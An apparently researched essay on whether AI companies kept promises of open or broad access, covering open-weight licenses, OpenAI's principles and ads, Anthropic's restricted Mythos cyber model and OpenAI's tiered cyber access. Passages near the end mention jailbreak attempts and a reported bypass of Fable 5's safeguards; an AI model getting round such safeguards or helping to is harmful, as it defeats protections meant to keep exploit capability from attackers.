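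Muse Spark Open is still a strong model. *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) reported that in Meta's own tests it scored 61.8 on a set of agent tasks, about twice the score of the next American open model listed. On a coding test, three Chinese open-weight models scored higher. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) estimated that the week's American releases had roughly halved the gap with the best Chinese open models. By early December, Amazon's Ergo had overtaken Muse Spark Open.

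The license is much narrower than Muse Glimmer's. Meta's announcement mentions only "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free, and the two fuller accounts differ on the main limit. Riley writes that a company selling the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement if its gross revenue has passed $20 million over 12 months. Lambert puts the limit at $20 million a month, counted across the whole business of a company that deploys the model. A hosting startup with revenue of $5 million a month would need Meta's agreement under Riley's version but not under Lambert's. Under either version, Meta has replaced a limit that affected a few very large companies with one that can apply to an ordinary cloud business.

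Products built on the model must carry a label, a rule Lambert says almost nobody followed under earlier licenses of this kind. Riley says Meta forbids military and critical-infrastructure uses, so the model fails the Open Source Initiative's requirement that people be free to use it for any purpose. Lambert says the conditions extend to the model's output, which leaves it unclear whether developers can safely train other models on that output. Two months earlier, Zuckerberg had asked American policymakers to protect the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Lambert expects many people to ignore the terms and Meta to pursue only the worst violations.

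Meta thus kept its August promise in a little over nine weeks, but by then Muse Spark 1.2 was no longer its best model. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported in September that Meta had released version 1.3 and would not say whether it would publish those weights. She also pointed out that the European Union's exemption for open-source models does not cover the most powerful ones, so publishing their weights brings a company little relief from regulation. Meta now sells its strongest models and gives away one that is a few months old. That is considerably more generous than what OpenAI, Google or Anthropic does with its leading models, but it falls short of the responsibly open-sourced general intelligence that Zuckerberg described in 2024.

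### Stability AI: open weights for those who earn little

Stability AI's slogan was "AI by the people, for the people". In August 2022 it published Stable Diffusion under a license that banned a list of harmful uses but let companies of any size use the model commercially for free.

Stability AI was losing money quickly, and late in 2023 it began to restrict commercial use of its new models. In December it introduced a paid membership, which it described as a balance between competitiveness and openness. Emad Mostaque resigned as chief executive in March 2024, saying that nobody would beat centralized AI with more centralized AI. That June the company released Stable Diffusion 3 Medium under an unpopular license. Civitai, a large site for sharing image models, temporarily banned the model because its lawyers were unsure what the license allowed.

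Stability AI retreated within weeks. Its revised license, summarized on a Hugging Face model page, allows free research and noncommercial use, as well as free commercial use by anyone with annual revenue below $1 million. Other commercial users need an enterprise license. ConductAtlas' *Stability AI Model License* shows the same free and enterprise tiers in 2026, with a new audio model added in May.

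Little has changed since 2022 for most people who make pictures at home. An animation studio with $2 million in revenue, however, would have paid nothing for the original Stable Diffusion and must now negotiate a price. Stability AI still publishes weights, so people can still study and modify its models. The company mainly restricted commercial use, which seems a reasonable compromise for a small firm with no other large business to pay for its research.

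### Mistral: closed, then open again

The French startup Mistral introduced itself in September 2023 by posting a link where anyone could download its first model, which had seven billion parameters and an Apache 2.0 license. Mistral argued that an open approach to AI was necessary to fight censorship and bias and to keep a few companies from controlling the technology.

Mistral departed from its promise of open weights earlier than people usually remember. In December 2023, while releasing the open-weight Mixtral, it offered a stronger model, Mistral Medium, only through its API. The public noticed in February 2024, when Mistral launched the closed Mistral Large and announced a partnership with Microsoft. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that commercial sales would fund expensive research and that Mistral would keep both open and closed models. OpenAI had also cited the need to fund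 research in 2020, but Mistral continued to publish weights while it sold access.

Mistral then gradually moved back toward openness. It published the weights of Mistral Large 2 in July 2024 for noncommercial use only. In January 2025 it said it was renewing its commitment to the Apache license for its general-purpose models, and in December 2025 it released the 675-billion-parameter Mistral Large 3 under that license. By then Chinese competitors had made strong open models common, so a closed model of similar ability would have been hard to sell. In October 2026 Mistral announced Mistral Large 4. Lambert noted on October 17 that the company had not yet released the weights.

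### xAI: opening last year's model

Musk sued OpenAI in February 2024, partly over its failure to share its technology. His company, xAI, had kept its model Grok private until then. In March he announced that xAI would open-source Grok, and six days later the company published the weights of Grok-1 under the Apache license, but not the training data.

At the launch of Grok 3 in February 2025, Musk said xAI would open-source each version once the next was fully out. He expected to release Grok 2 within a few months, when Grok 3 was stable. xAI published Grok 2 in August. Grok 4 had come out by then, so under a strict reading of Musk's rule, xAI should have open-sourced Grok 3 as well. Grok 2's license was also more restrictive than Grok 1's and barred people from using the model to train other models.

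In August 2025 Musk promised to open Grok 3 in about six months, around February 2026. It is unclear whether xAI kept this promise. A policy of opening the previous version keeps the marginal risk low, but xAI set no fixed dates and decided when a model counted as "fully out".

### Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek

Alibaba, one of the two best-known Chinese developers of open models, has published weights for its Qwen models since August 2023. In 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said he wanted Qwen to become the Android of the AI era. Android is a free operating system that made Google's services hard to avoid. Developers who use Qwen need computers to run it on, and they can rent them from Alibaba, which owns China's largest cloud business.

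Alibaba never promised to open everything, and it often withheld the weights of its top models. It sold Qwen2.5-Max in January 2025 and Qwen3-Max that September only as services, though it released most of the smaller models in both families under the Apache license. It has still stayed among the leaders in open weights. Riley lists Qwen3.8 among the Chinese open models that beat Muse Spark Open at coding in October 2026.

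DeepSeek, which grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, has been more consistent. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that DeepSeek would not go closed. He said that a closed model protects a company only briefly when the technology is changing fast, and that publishing attracts talented people. DeepSeek then published the weights of its best models, V3 and R1, when it launched them. R1's license allows people to train other models on its output, which Meta's terms have either banned or allowed only with conditions. DeepSeek was still publishing weights in 2026, when Lambert compared Muse Spark Open with DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. Like xAI, it does not publish its training data.

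Liang argues, much as Zuckerberg did in 2024, that secrecy brings little advantage and openness attracts help. DeepSeek has so far kept its weights open, perhaps because a hedge fund financed it early on and it faced less pressure to sell access. Alibaba could also afford to give models away, since it sells the computing power to run them. Stability AI and Mistral had to earn their money from the models, and both restricted them within about 15 months of their first releases.

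### Promises and positions

| Company | Promise | Date | First departure | Reason given | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Build general intelligence and "open source it responsibly" | January 2024 | Closed Muse Spark, April 2026 | Beforehand: safety, models too large for others, helping competitors | Best models closed; Muse Spark Open downloadable with restrictions |
| Stability AI | "AI by the people, for the people", with free commercial use | August 2022 | Limits on commercial use, late 2023 | Balancing competitiveness and openness | Weights published; companies above $1 million in revenue need a paid license |
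| Mistral | An open approach to AI | September 2023 | API-only Mistral Medium, December 2023 | Sales pay for research | Open and closed models; Large 4 announced before its weights |
| xAI | Open each Grok version once the next is out | February 2025 | Grok 2 late, Grok 3 still closed when Grok 4 launched, July 2025 | Waiting for the newer model to be stable | Grok-1 and Grok 2 downloadable; Grok 3 release unconfirmed |
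| Alibaba | Publish Qwen models, though never all of them | August 2023 | None strictly; largest "Max" models sold only as services | No general reason | Among the leading open-weight developers |
| DeepSeek | Not to go closed | 2024 | None known | Not applicable | Still publishing its models' weights |

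## Access for everyone and access for a few

While Meta, Mistral and others argued over who could download weights, OpenAI had come to measure broad distribution by how many people use its products. By that measure, a company can keep its promise by continuing to add users, even if it owns the models, sets the rules and publishes nothing. In its June 2026 policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) called itself "committed to making our technology freely and safely accessible" and cited the make-up of ChatGPT's users as evidence.

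### What free access has achieved

The case for this reading is strong. Altman put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million in October 2025, and OpenAI reported more than 900 million in February 2026, about one in nine people alive. Downloadable weights have never reached that many people. Meta counted a billion downloads of its Llama models by March 2025, but that total covers two years and includes repeat downloads by developers. Someone with a cheap phone and no technical training can use ChatGPT, whereas running Muse Spark Open takes about a terabyte of memory.

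Prices have fallen too. In March 2023, developers paid $30 per million tokens to send text to GPT-4 and $60 per million for its answers. In August 2025, they paid $1.25 and $10 for GPT-5, a much stronger model, and OpenAI gave free users limited access to it on the day it came out. The saving is large, but smaller than the per-token prices suggest, because newer models often write out long reasoning before they answer.

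OpenAI's evidence about who these users are is less convincing. The company says they include as many women as men, and more people earning under $100,000 than over it, which it describes as "mirroring the broader global workforce". But the great majority of the world's workers earn far less than $100,000, and OpenAI does not give the percentage of its users who earn less than that. If it were 60 percent, ChatGPT's users would be much richer than the workforce as a whole.

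### Advertising and computing power

A lab that aims to reach more people can use that goal to justify almost anything that pays for wider access. In May 2024 Altman told an audience at Harvard that he considered advertising a last resort. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT in the United States, on the free plan and on Go, its $8-a-month subscription. It said ads would let more people use its tools with fewer limits or without paying.

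The argument for ads is sound but limited. Every answer uses computing power, most users pay nothing, and someone has to cover the cost. When Anthropic promised in February to keep its chatbot Claude free of ads, and mocked chatbot ads in television commercials, Altman replied that Anthropic sold an expensive product to rich people while OpenAI had to reach billions who could not afford a subscription. Anthropic also has a free plan, but far fewer people use it than OpenAI's.

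Ads also change what free users get. OpenAI now earns more when they ask about things to buy, which creates the same conflict of interest that critics found in Meta's plans for personal agents. OpenAI promised that ads would stay separate from answers and not influence them, and that advertisers would not see conversations. Users largely have to trust that ads do not influence answers, because they cannot inspect the model. People on the more expensive plans see no ads.

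Altman has used the same reasoning to explain OpenAI's spending on computing. In his April 2026 post *Our principles*, he conceded that buying huge amounts of computing power on relatively small revenue, and building data centers around the world, could "look weird". He said both came from a belief in "universal prosperity", which requires AI to become very cheap. A shortage of computing does limit access. When Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it included the model in subscriptions for only two weeks and planned to charge separately after that until it had enough capacity.

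A company that only wanted to outgrow its rivals would buy the same data centers as OpenAI. Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) noted that OpenAI opposes concentrated power but is itself one of the most powerful companies in the industry, and depends on large investors and enormous computing power. A fair test would be how much of the new capacity goes to people who pay nothing, but OpenAI has not committed to any share.

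### Reading the April 2026 principles

Altman listed five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He began with a choice between a few companies controlling superintelligence and people holding power "in a decentralized way". He wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to put truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible". This wording is closer to the founding sentence of 2015 than anything in the Charter, although it still omits "evenly".

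Democratization comes first and takes up only two sentences. In the first, Altman promised to resist the technology's potential to "consolidate power in the hands of the few". In the second, he wrote that OpenAI must give everyone access and ensure that key decisions about AI come from democratic processes, "and not just" from AI labs. OpenAI can already provide access through its products. Altman named no process or date for making decisions democratically and gave no example of a decision that OpenAI would hand over, and the word "just" leaves the labs a share in those decisions.

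OpenAI came closest to naming a mechanism in its June policy agenda. It supports laws in California, New York and Illinois on catastrophic risk reporting, whistleblower protection and penalties for developers who neglect safety. It also wants Congress to require CAISI, the government's testing center, to evaluate the strongest models, and then to let federal law override state laws on the same risks. Such laws would let elected officials constrain a lab but would not give the public a say in who gets a model, what it costs or whether it carries ads. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* also asked how democratic decisions would work while AI labs put millions into lobbying through political action committees.

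Altman's wording in 2026 is weaker than the Charter's. In 2018 OpenAI committed to using its influence for everyone's benefit, and to stop competing with a careful rival that was close to AGI. In 2026 Altman wrote that OpenAI would "resist", "needs to ensure", "believes" and "wants". He used "committed" once, about "doing our part to make the future better than the past", a promise too vague for anyone to show that OpenAI had broken it. The firmest commitments are to be transparent about when, how and why the principles change, and to spend a significant part of the Foundation's resources on resilience.

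OpenAI also changed what it promised to prevent. In the Charter, it limited its own conduct by promising not to enable uses of AI that unduly concentrate power. In the principles, it promises to resist the technology's tendency to concentrate power, which a company can sincerely do while growing very powerful itself.

Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, pointed out that OpenAI's new principles omit the promise to step aside for a rival. Altman neither mentioned the Charter nor withdrew it, so the omission does not repeal the promise. He expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and other AGI projects on serious safety problems "before proceeding further", which is much less than stopping to help a competitor.

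Under adaptability, Altman wrote that he could imagine future periods in which OpenAI would "have to trade off some empowerment for more resilience". Empowerment meant giving users wide latitude and useful products, and resilience meant society's defenses against dangers such as engineered pathogens and AI-assisted hacking. In effect, OpenAI may give its users less while defenders catch up. Altman did not say what would trigger this, how long it could last or who would decide. OpenAI had already made a trade of this kind twelve days earlier, when it began offering a less restricted model for cybersecurity work only to vetted customers.

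Measured against Seger and colleagues' four meanings of "democratize", the principles are uneven:

| Meaning | What Altman wrote | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Everyone gets access, through easy-to-use products | Firm, and largely under way |
| Development | Nothing about sharing weights, code or methods, beyond calling the GPT-2 worry misplaced | Absent |
| Profits | Governments "may need to consider new economic models" | Left to governments |
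| Governance | Democratic processes for key decisions | An aim without a process |

In its policy agenda, OpenAI mentions public wealth funds and changes to taxation among the ideas it wants to develop with policymakers, but it does not propose a tax rate or offer a share of its own earnings.

The Decoder's best observation is that Altman's post opens with a choice between rule by a few companies and power held by the people, leaving out a third possibility, many competing providers. This omission lets OpenAI present itself as a force for decentralization while remaining a central supplier. According to Desmarais, Altman had written on his own blog earlier in April 2026 that AGI had a "ring of power" about it and that the answer was for "no one to have the ring". That recalls the founders' safety argument of 2015, but OpenAI can change or close any ChatGPT account.

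### Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, never promised open weights and has kept the weights of its Claude models private. In June 2026 it described its goal as bringing advanced AI "to as many users as possible, as quickly and as safely as we can". By then OpenAI's stated goal was almost the same, although the two companies had made very different founding promises. This suggests that OpenAI's original promise no longer did much to set it apart.

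On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model, but did not offer it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

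After finding a flaw, an attacker must still write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. Anthropic tested its models' ability to do this on flaws in the Firefox browser, and *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary* (Willison, 2026) quotes the results. Anthropic's previous best model produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181.

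The model went to eleven launch partners, including Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it only for cybersecurity. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage, after which partners would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million of output.

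Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report on the model, gives the model's hacking ability as the main reason for withholding it. A footnote adds that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous models, did not require the decision. Anthropic deserves some credit for doing more than its rules required, but the policy therefore gave outsiders no threshold for judging when the restriction should begin or end.

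### How far access to Mythos widened

| 2026 | Who could use what |
|---|---|
| April 7 | About 50 organizations get Mythos Preview |
| June 2 | Anthropic invites about 150 more, in over 15 countries |
| June 9 | General release of Fable 5, a version with safeguards; partners get Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed |
| June 12 | Nobody; a US government order leads Anthropic to switch both off |
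| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| August 21 | Business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code, without direct access to it |
| October 6 | Security professionals can apply for three levels of access |
| November | Mythos 5.2 remains limited to vetted organizations |

The public waited nine weeks for Fable 5, a model of Mythos's class. Separate AI programs detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model by training on its answers, and pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, so most people got nearly the full model. The restrictions affect a few honest users much more. At launch, a biologist working on gene therapy would have had most questions in their field answered by the weaker model.

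Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2, 2026) that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. A week later it called its safeguards "robust enough". It had already told customers in late May that a release was coming soon, so the work was probably almost finished by June 2, and that day's statement may have been too pessimistic. Still, anyone relying on Anthropic's word to judge the danger would have received two different answers.

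The August change moved furthest from the original idea of sharing the technology. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that most of the risk comes from letting people instruct a model directly. A customer who receives only a list of flaws and suggested repairs cannot steer the model toward an attack. Customers of the GPT-3 API could write their own requests, whereas these customers get the benefits without access to the model. This could protect a great many people, but it leaves Anthropic to decide which benefits to offer.

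Mythos also became cheaper, though Anthropic had to approve anyone who wanted to use it. By November *Claude Mythos 5.2* listed a starting price of $8 and $40 per million tokens, about a third of the April price.

### OpenAI's restricted models

OpenAI started its own program first. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published in February, describes a pilot that loosened restrictions for people who verified their identity. By April, OpenAI was expanding the pilot to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) names "democratized access" as the first principle and argues that it is neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI would rely on objective criteria such as identity checks, and automate them over time. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product*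 (2026) reports that even government agencies had to go through the same vetting as companies.

In practice, OpenAI built tiers of access. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes how they differed in May 2026. If an ordinary user asked GPT-5.5 for a working exploit of a published flaw, it refused or offered safer help. For a verified defender, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable test program. GPT-5.5-Cyber, available only to defenders of critical infrastructure, would also prepare the exploit for use against a live system.

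In August OpenAI introduced two levels of a program called Daybreak, but only the upper level gave users much more help with advanced hacking than the public model did. In tests reported by Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), the upper-level model answered 95 percent of advanced hacking requests, the lower-level model 2 percent, and the public model 1.5 percent.

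OpenAI's general models followed a similar course. In June the White House asked the company to give GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed to the limited launch and released GPT-5.6 broadly about two weeks later, on July 9.

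OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, after delaying the launch to test it further. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates it as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, which means that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, and ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Daybreak organizations got Astra first, and paying subscribers and API customers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The rollout did not include the free plan, although thirteen months earlier OpenAI had given GPT-5 to free users on its first day. Subscribers complained about the wait, and Altman apologized, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*.

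OpenAI and Anthropic ended up with much the same arrangement. Each offers the public a model with stricter safeguards, usually after a delay, and offers a more permissive one only to organizations it approves. OpenAI verifies the identities of more people, and Anthropic began with a shorter list.

### The argument for going slowly

The case for restricting a model like Mythos has six premises:

1. The model can find and exploit serious flaws that people and older tools have missed, cheaply enough to do so on a large scale.
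2. An attacker can use a flaw at once, while defenders need weeks or months to repair every affected machine.
3. Attackers will get a comparable model fairly soon, so withholding this one only buys time.
4. Defenders with early access will use that time to repair the software most people depend on.
5. Safeguards that would make the model safe for everyone are not ready.
6. The company can identify the defenders who should go first.

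If all six hold, giving everyone the model on the same day would favor attackers, and a short restriction would leave most people safer. The restriction should end when defenders have caught up, when attackers have equally good tools, or when the safeguards work.

*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, a short post by the security expert Schneier (2026), called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. The post offers no comparison between models to support the denial. The episode resembles OpenAI's warning about GPT-2, but outsiders could check some of the evidence for Mythos's ability. Willison found that the OpenBSD flaw was indeed in 27-year-old code and had been repaired two weeks before the announcement. Willison also quoted maintainers of widely used software who said that AI-generated reports of flaws had recently become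 good, and concluded that the caution was warranted.

Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models of this class within six to twelve months. OpenAI seems to have been faster. A source told Axios in May, a month after Anthropic's announcement, that GPT-5.5-Cyber was roughly on par with Mythos, although OpenAI restricted that model too. The lag before anyone can download such a model matters more. Epoch AI's October estimate of six to seven months for hacking suggests that defenders had perhaps half a year.

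The case is weakest on whether the partners used their access well. Anthropic reported in June that they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Schneier objected that almost none of the flaws in its status report had a repair yet, and that the company was withholding details and asking people to trust it. Anthropic agreed that the bottleneck had moved to checking, disclosing and repairing flaws. If so, a narrow list of partners may be the wrong remedy, because finding more flaws adds little while too few people are repairing them. The $35 million in credits that Anthropic set aside in August for open-source security and the access it gives to suggested repairs partly address this objection.

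The release of Fable 5 tested the premise about safeguards. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks all of a model's forbidden abilities, though Britain's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a short trial. Three days after the launch, the US government acted on reports that someone had bypassed the safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the bypass was narrow and had revealed only simple, known flaws that other public models could also find. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* judged the slow rollout justified but concluded that a public model's guardrails can fail. Anthropic itself expects someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually and relies on monitoring to limit the damage.

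### Who chooses whom to protect

The objection to letting the company choose is harder to answer. Anthropic's first partners included some of the world's richest companies, and two of them, Amazon and Google, are investors in Anthropic. There is a good reason to begin with such companies, since a flaw in Windows or Chrome exposes hundreds of millions of people, and everyone benefits from the repair. In June Anthropic estimated that, for most of its new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new group also covered neglected fields such as water, power and healthcare. Anthropic did not name its members, though 9to5Mac (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that they included Samsung and NATO.

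Repairs to Windows do not fix flaws in a regional hospital chain's own booking software. A million-line program is roughly ten million tokens, so having Mythos Preview read it once would have cost about $250 at the April price. A serious search takes many passes, but a hospital chain could afford several. Without approval, though, it had no ordinary way to buy what the chosen organizations had until Anthropic opened its code-scanning service to business customers in August.

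Restricting access can also give the chosen companies a commercial advantage. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which all sell security products, were launch partners of Anthropic, and in August OpenAI let them build its Daybreak models into their products. An Axios headline called Anthropic and OpenAI "cybersecurity's kingmakers". A startup with a better product but no access has to compete with the three security companies.

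Altman made a version of this complaint in April. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* quotes him as saying that some people had long wanted to keep AI "in the hands of a smaller group of people". He granted that some safety concerns were legitimate, but thought "fear-based marketing" was probably the most effective way to justify such control. Five months later, OpenAI gave Astra to selected organizations first. OpenAI's identity checks answer the charge of favoritism better than a private list would, since applicants can at least know what to prove. But OpenAI still chooses which verified applicants get its most permissive models.

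In June 2026 the US government, rather than the lab, decided who could use Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Its order barred every foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, and Anthropic could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the government first restored access for a small group of American cybersecurity firms. It lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on procedures for future models and report malicious activity, but it kept the right to reimpose them. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch". A company in Lyon that had built its product on Fable 5 lost access to the model for nearly three weeks and had no say in the decision.

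Altman had written in April that labs should not be the only ones making key decisions about AI. In this case an elected government made one, and both companies objected to the process. Anthropic, which had received a letter without specific details, wanted a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". OpenAI cooperated with the request about GPT-5.6 but wrote that this kind of government process "keeps the best tools from users" and should not become the long-term default, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Objecting to an improvised decision is consistent with wanting public ones. But the executive order President Trump signed that month only set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers may show the government new models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners.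 It does not settle which hospitals, companies or countries should come next, so the labs still mostly decide.

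## Were the changes principled or commercial?

The companies that decide who may use their strongest models also make money by selling them. They have mostly cited safety as the reason for their restrictions, and sometimes the cost of research. Musk and other critics attribute the restrictions to profit. Outsiders cannot observe a company's motives, which may be mixed, but they can check whether it acted as its stated reasons required.

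In this section, a commercial reason concerns a company's revenue, investors or competitive position. A principled reason concerns the effects on other people, and would still hold if the company had nothing to gain. Raising money for a public mission falls between the two, and is principled only to the extent that the company gives up money when the mission requires it.

### Four tests of a stated reason

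A reason is more likely to have been principled if people in the company:

1. gave it to one another in private as well as to the public;
2. gave it before they had money riding on the decision;
3. followed it when this cost them something;
4. lifted the restriction once the risk proved small.

People can sincerely give a reason in private and still be fooling themselves, since they often come to believe what benefits them. It is better evidence if a company follows its stated reason even when doing so loses money, because an excuse isn't worth that loss. The last test, whether a company lifts a restriction once the reason for it no longer applies, gets the least attention because companies explain restrictions when they impose them but rarely announce that the reason has expired.

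A lab can also have both motives. A landlord who bans barbecues on balconies prevents fires and pays less for insurance, and there may be no answer to which was the real reason. A more useful question is whether the landlord would keep the ban if the insurer withdrew the discount, or if tenants bought grills that could not start a fire. For AI labs, the informative cases are models that are no longer dangerous but still worth money, and models that are dangerous but would sell well.

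### When giving a model away is good business

Openness can be a commercial choice as well as a principled one, because companies often profit from it. Economists call two products complements if people use them together, so that a lower price for one raises demand for the other. Suppose a firm has $100,000 a year for a customer-service chatbot and would spend $40,000 on the model and $60,000 on renting computers to run it. If the model becomes free, the firm can spend the whole budget on computers and serve more customers. The $40,000 then goes to the company renting out the computers instead of the company selling the model.

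This helps explain why Alibaba, which rents out computers, kept publishing weights, while Stability AI and Mistral, which had little to sell except their models, soon restricted some of them. David Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker argued more broadly in *Open (For Business)* (2023) that large companies can use open AI to set the standards that others build to and to benefit from the unpaid work of outside developers.

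In the October 2022 email to OpenAI's board that Willison reprinted, Altman gave a different commercial reason for releasing a model for free, which was that it would make it harder for newcomers to raise money. Investors have little reason to fund a startup whose planned product is already free. The release would have cost OpenAI little as long as customers would pay for something better.

In a January 2018 email in the *OpenAI Email Archives*, Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher whom Musk had hired for Tesla, warned Musk that OpenAI might be helping Google "for free" if it kept publishing but could not compete seriously. Google could copy any advance and apply it on a larger scale, he wrote. Musk forwarded the email to Sutskever and Brockman and called it "exactly right". The argument is commercial, but someone who feared a Google monopoly could also make it on principle.

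### Who released the evidence

Most of the private evidence concerns OpenAI, because Musk's lawsuit brought its files into the open. Each side published what helped it.

| Written | Document | Who made it public, and why |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 and 2018 | Emails on becoming "less open" and on needing billions a year | OpenAI, in March 2024, to answer Musk's lawsuit |
| 2017 | Emails and messages about a for-profit company | OpenAI, in December 2024, to show that Musk had wanted one too; others came out through the lawsuit |
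| 2017 | Brockman's private journal | Musk's lawyers obtained it and quoted it to show deceit; OpenAI answered with longer extracts in January 2026 |
| March 2018 | Kevin Scott's email about OpenAI's donors | It surfaced in court records, and Musk's lawyers used it against Microsoft |
| October 2022 | Altman's email to the board | It came out in the 2026 case |

Musk was suing for breach of contract, among other claims, when OpenAI released the first batch (Fortune, 2024). Both sides trimmed their quotations. OpenAI did so with Sutskever's remark about recruitment, and Musk's lawyers did so when they wrote in a filing that he had insisted OpenAI remain "essentially" a philanthropic endeavor. According to the fuller call notes in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Musk had asked how to move from a nonprofit to something "essentially philanthropic" that was also a company.

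### The 2017 estimate of billions

In September 2016, OpenAI's founders could still afford to be selective about funding. Microsoft offered them $60 million of computing for $10 million, on terms that included promoting its products. Musk told Altman that the offer made him nauseous, and Altman got the promotion clause dropped. Musk later wrote that not looking like Microsoft's marketing tool was worth far more than $50 million.

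Nine months later, in emails that OpenAI (2024) published, Sutskever wrote that a competitive laboratory needed a computer cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before. He explained that a large cluster had once only let Google run more experiments at a time, so a university laboratory could still compete, but new methods let hundreds of processors work on one experiment.

In July 2017 he proposed expanding OpenAI's cluster from 600 graphics processors to 5,000, at a cost of up to $12 million plus $5 million to $6 million to run it for a year. Spending would then have to grow exponentially, although he thought AGI could be built with less than $10 billion of hardware. The nonprofit received $33.2 million in contributions that year. At that rate, raising $10 billion would have taken about 300 years.

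Musk largely agreed. Brockman reported on July 13 that Musk thought the nonprofit had been right early on but might not be any longer. Eight days later Musk sent his colleagues an article on China's AI plans and suggested it was another reason to change course. Brockman proposed a nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company making AI and hardware from 2018, and later a government project.

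This evidence does well on the first two tests. The founders gave one another the same reason that OpenAI later gave the public, and did so before they had outside investors. Elon Musk, who later sued them, accepted that reason. In December 2018, after leaving the board, he told them that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

The emails also qualify the argument, because the need for money was not immediate. In notes from November 2017, Brockman wrote that OpenAI could use at most $150 million in 2018 and that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". In September, Shivon Zilis, the go-between for Musk and OpenAI, had reported that Brockman and Sutskever thought they could raise hundreds of millions in donations, while Altman was sure only of tens of millions. One possible donor might have given around $100 million if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. OpenAI could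 perhaps have continued as it was for another year or two, but nobody had a plan for raising billions that way.

OpenAI needed billions partly because it wanted to lead. Sutskever wrote in the July email that OpenAI had to have the best AI results every year and "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to chips from the startup Cerebras. The founders had wanted a leading laboratory from the beginning. But the safety argument they made publicly in 2015 relied on many people having AI of similar strength, which is close to the opposite of one laboratory having an overwhelming advantage.

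Investors wanted access to the technology as well as profit. In March 2018 Zilis told Musk that Altman was designing an investment for four or five large companies, with returns capped at 50 times the money they put in. Zilis wrote that the companies seemed willing to invest "just for access reasons". When Microsoft bought its exclusive license to GPT-3 two years later, it got the kind of privileged access these companies had wanted. Raising money from companies that want the technology for themselves makes it harder to give the technology to everyone.

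### The dispute over control

The founders agreed on a for-profit company but could not agree on who would run it. In August 2017 Zilis listed their open questions for Musk. Brockman and Sutskever's one fixed condition was an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. Musk wanted to be chief executive and, according to messages between Zilis and Brockman, to hold between 50 and 60 percent of the shares. In a September email he proposed that he appoint four directors and the others three, which meant he would "unequivocally have initial control". He expected his influence to fall to about a quarter as the board grew to sixteen. PBS reported that he gave a similar account at the trial, comparing the expected fall in his influence to the decline of his stake in Tesla.

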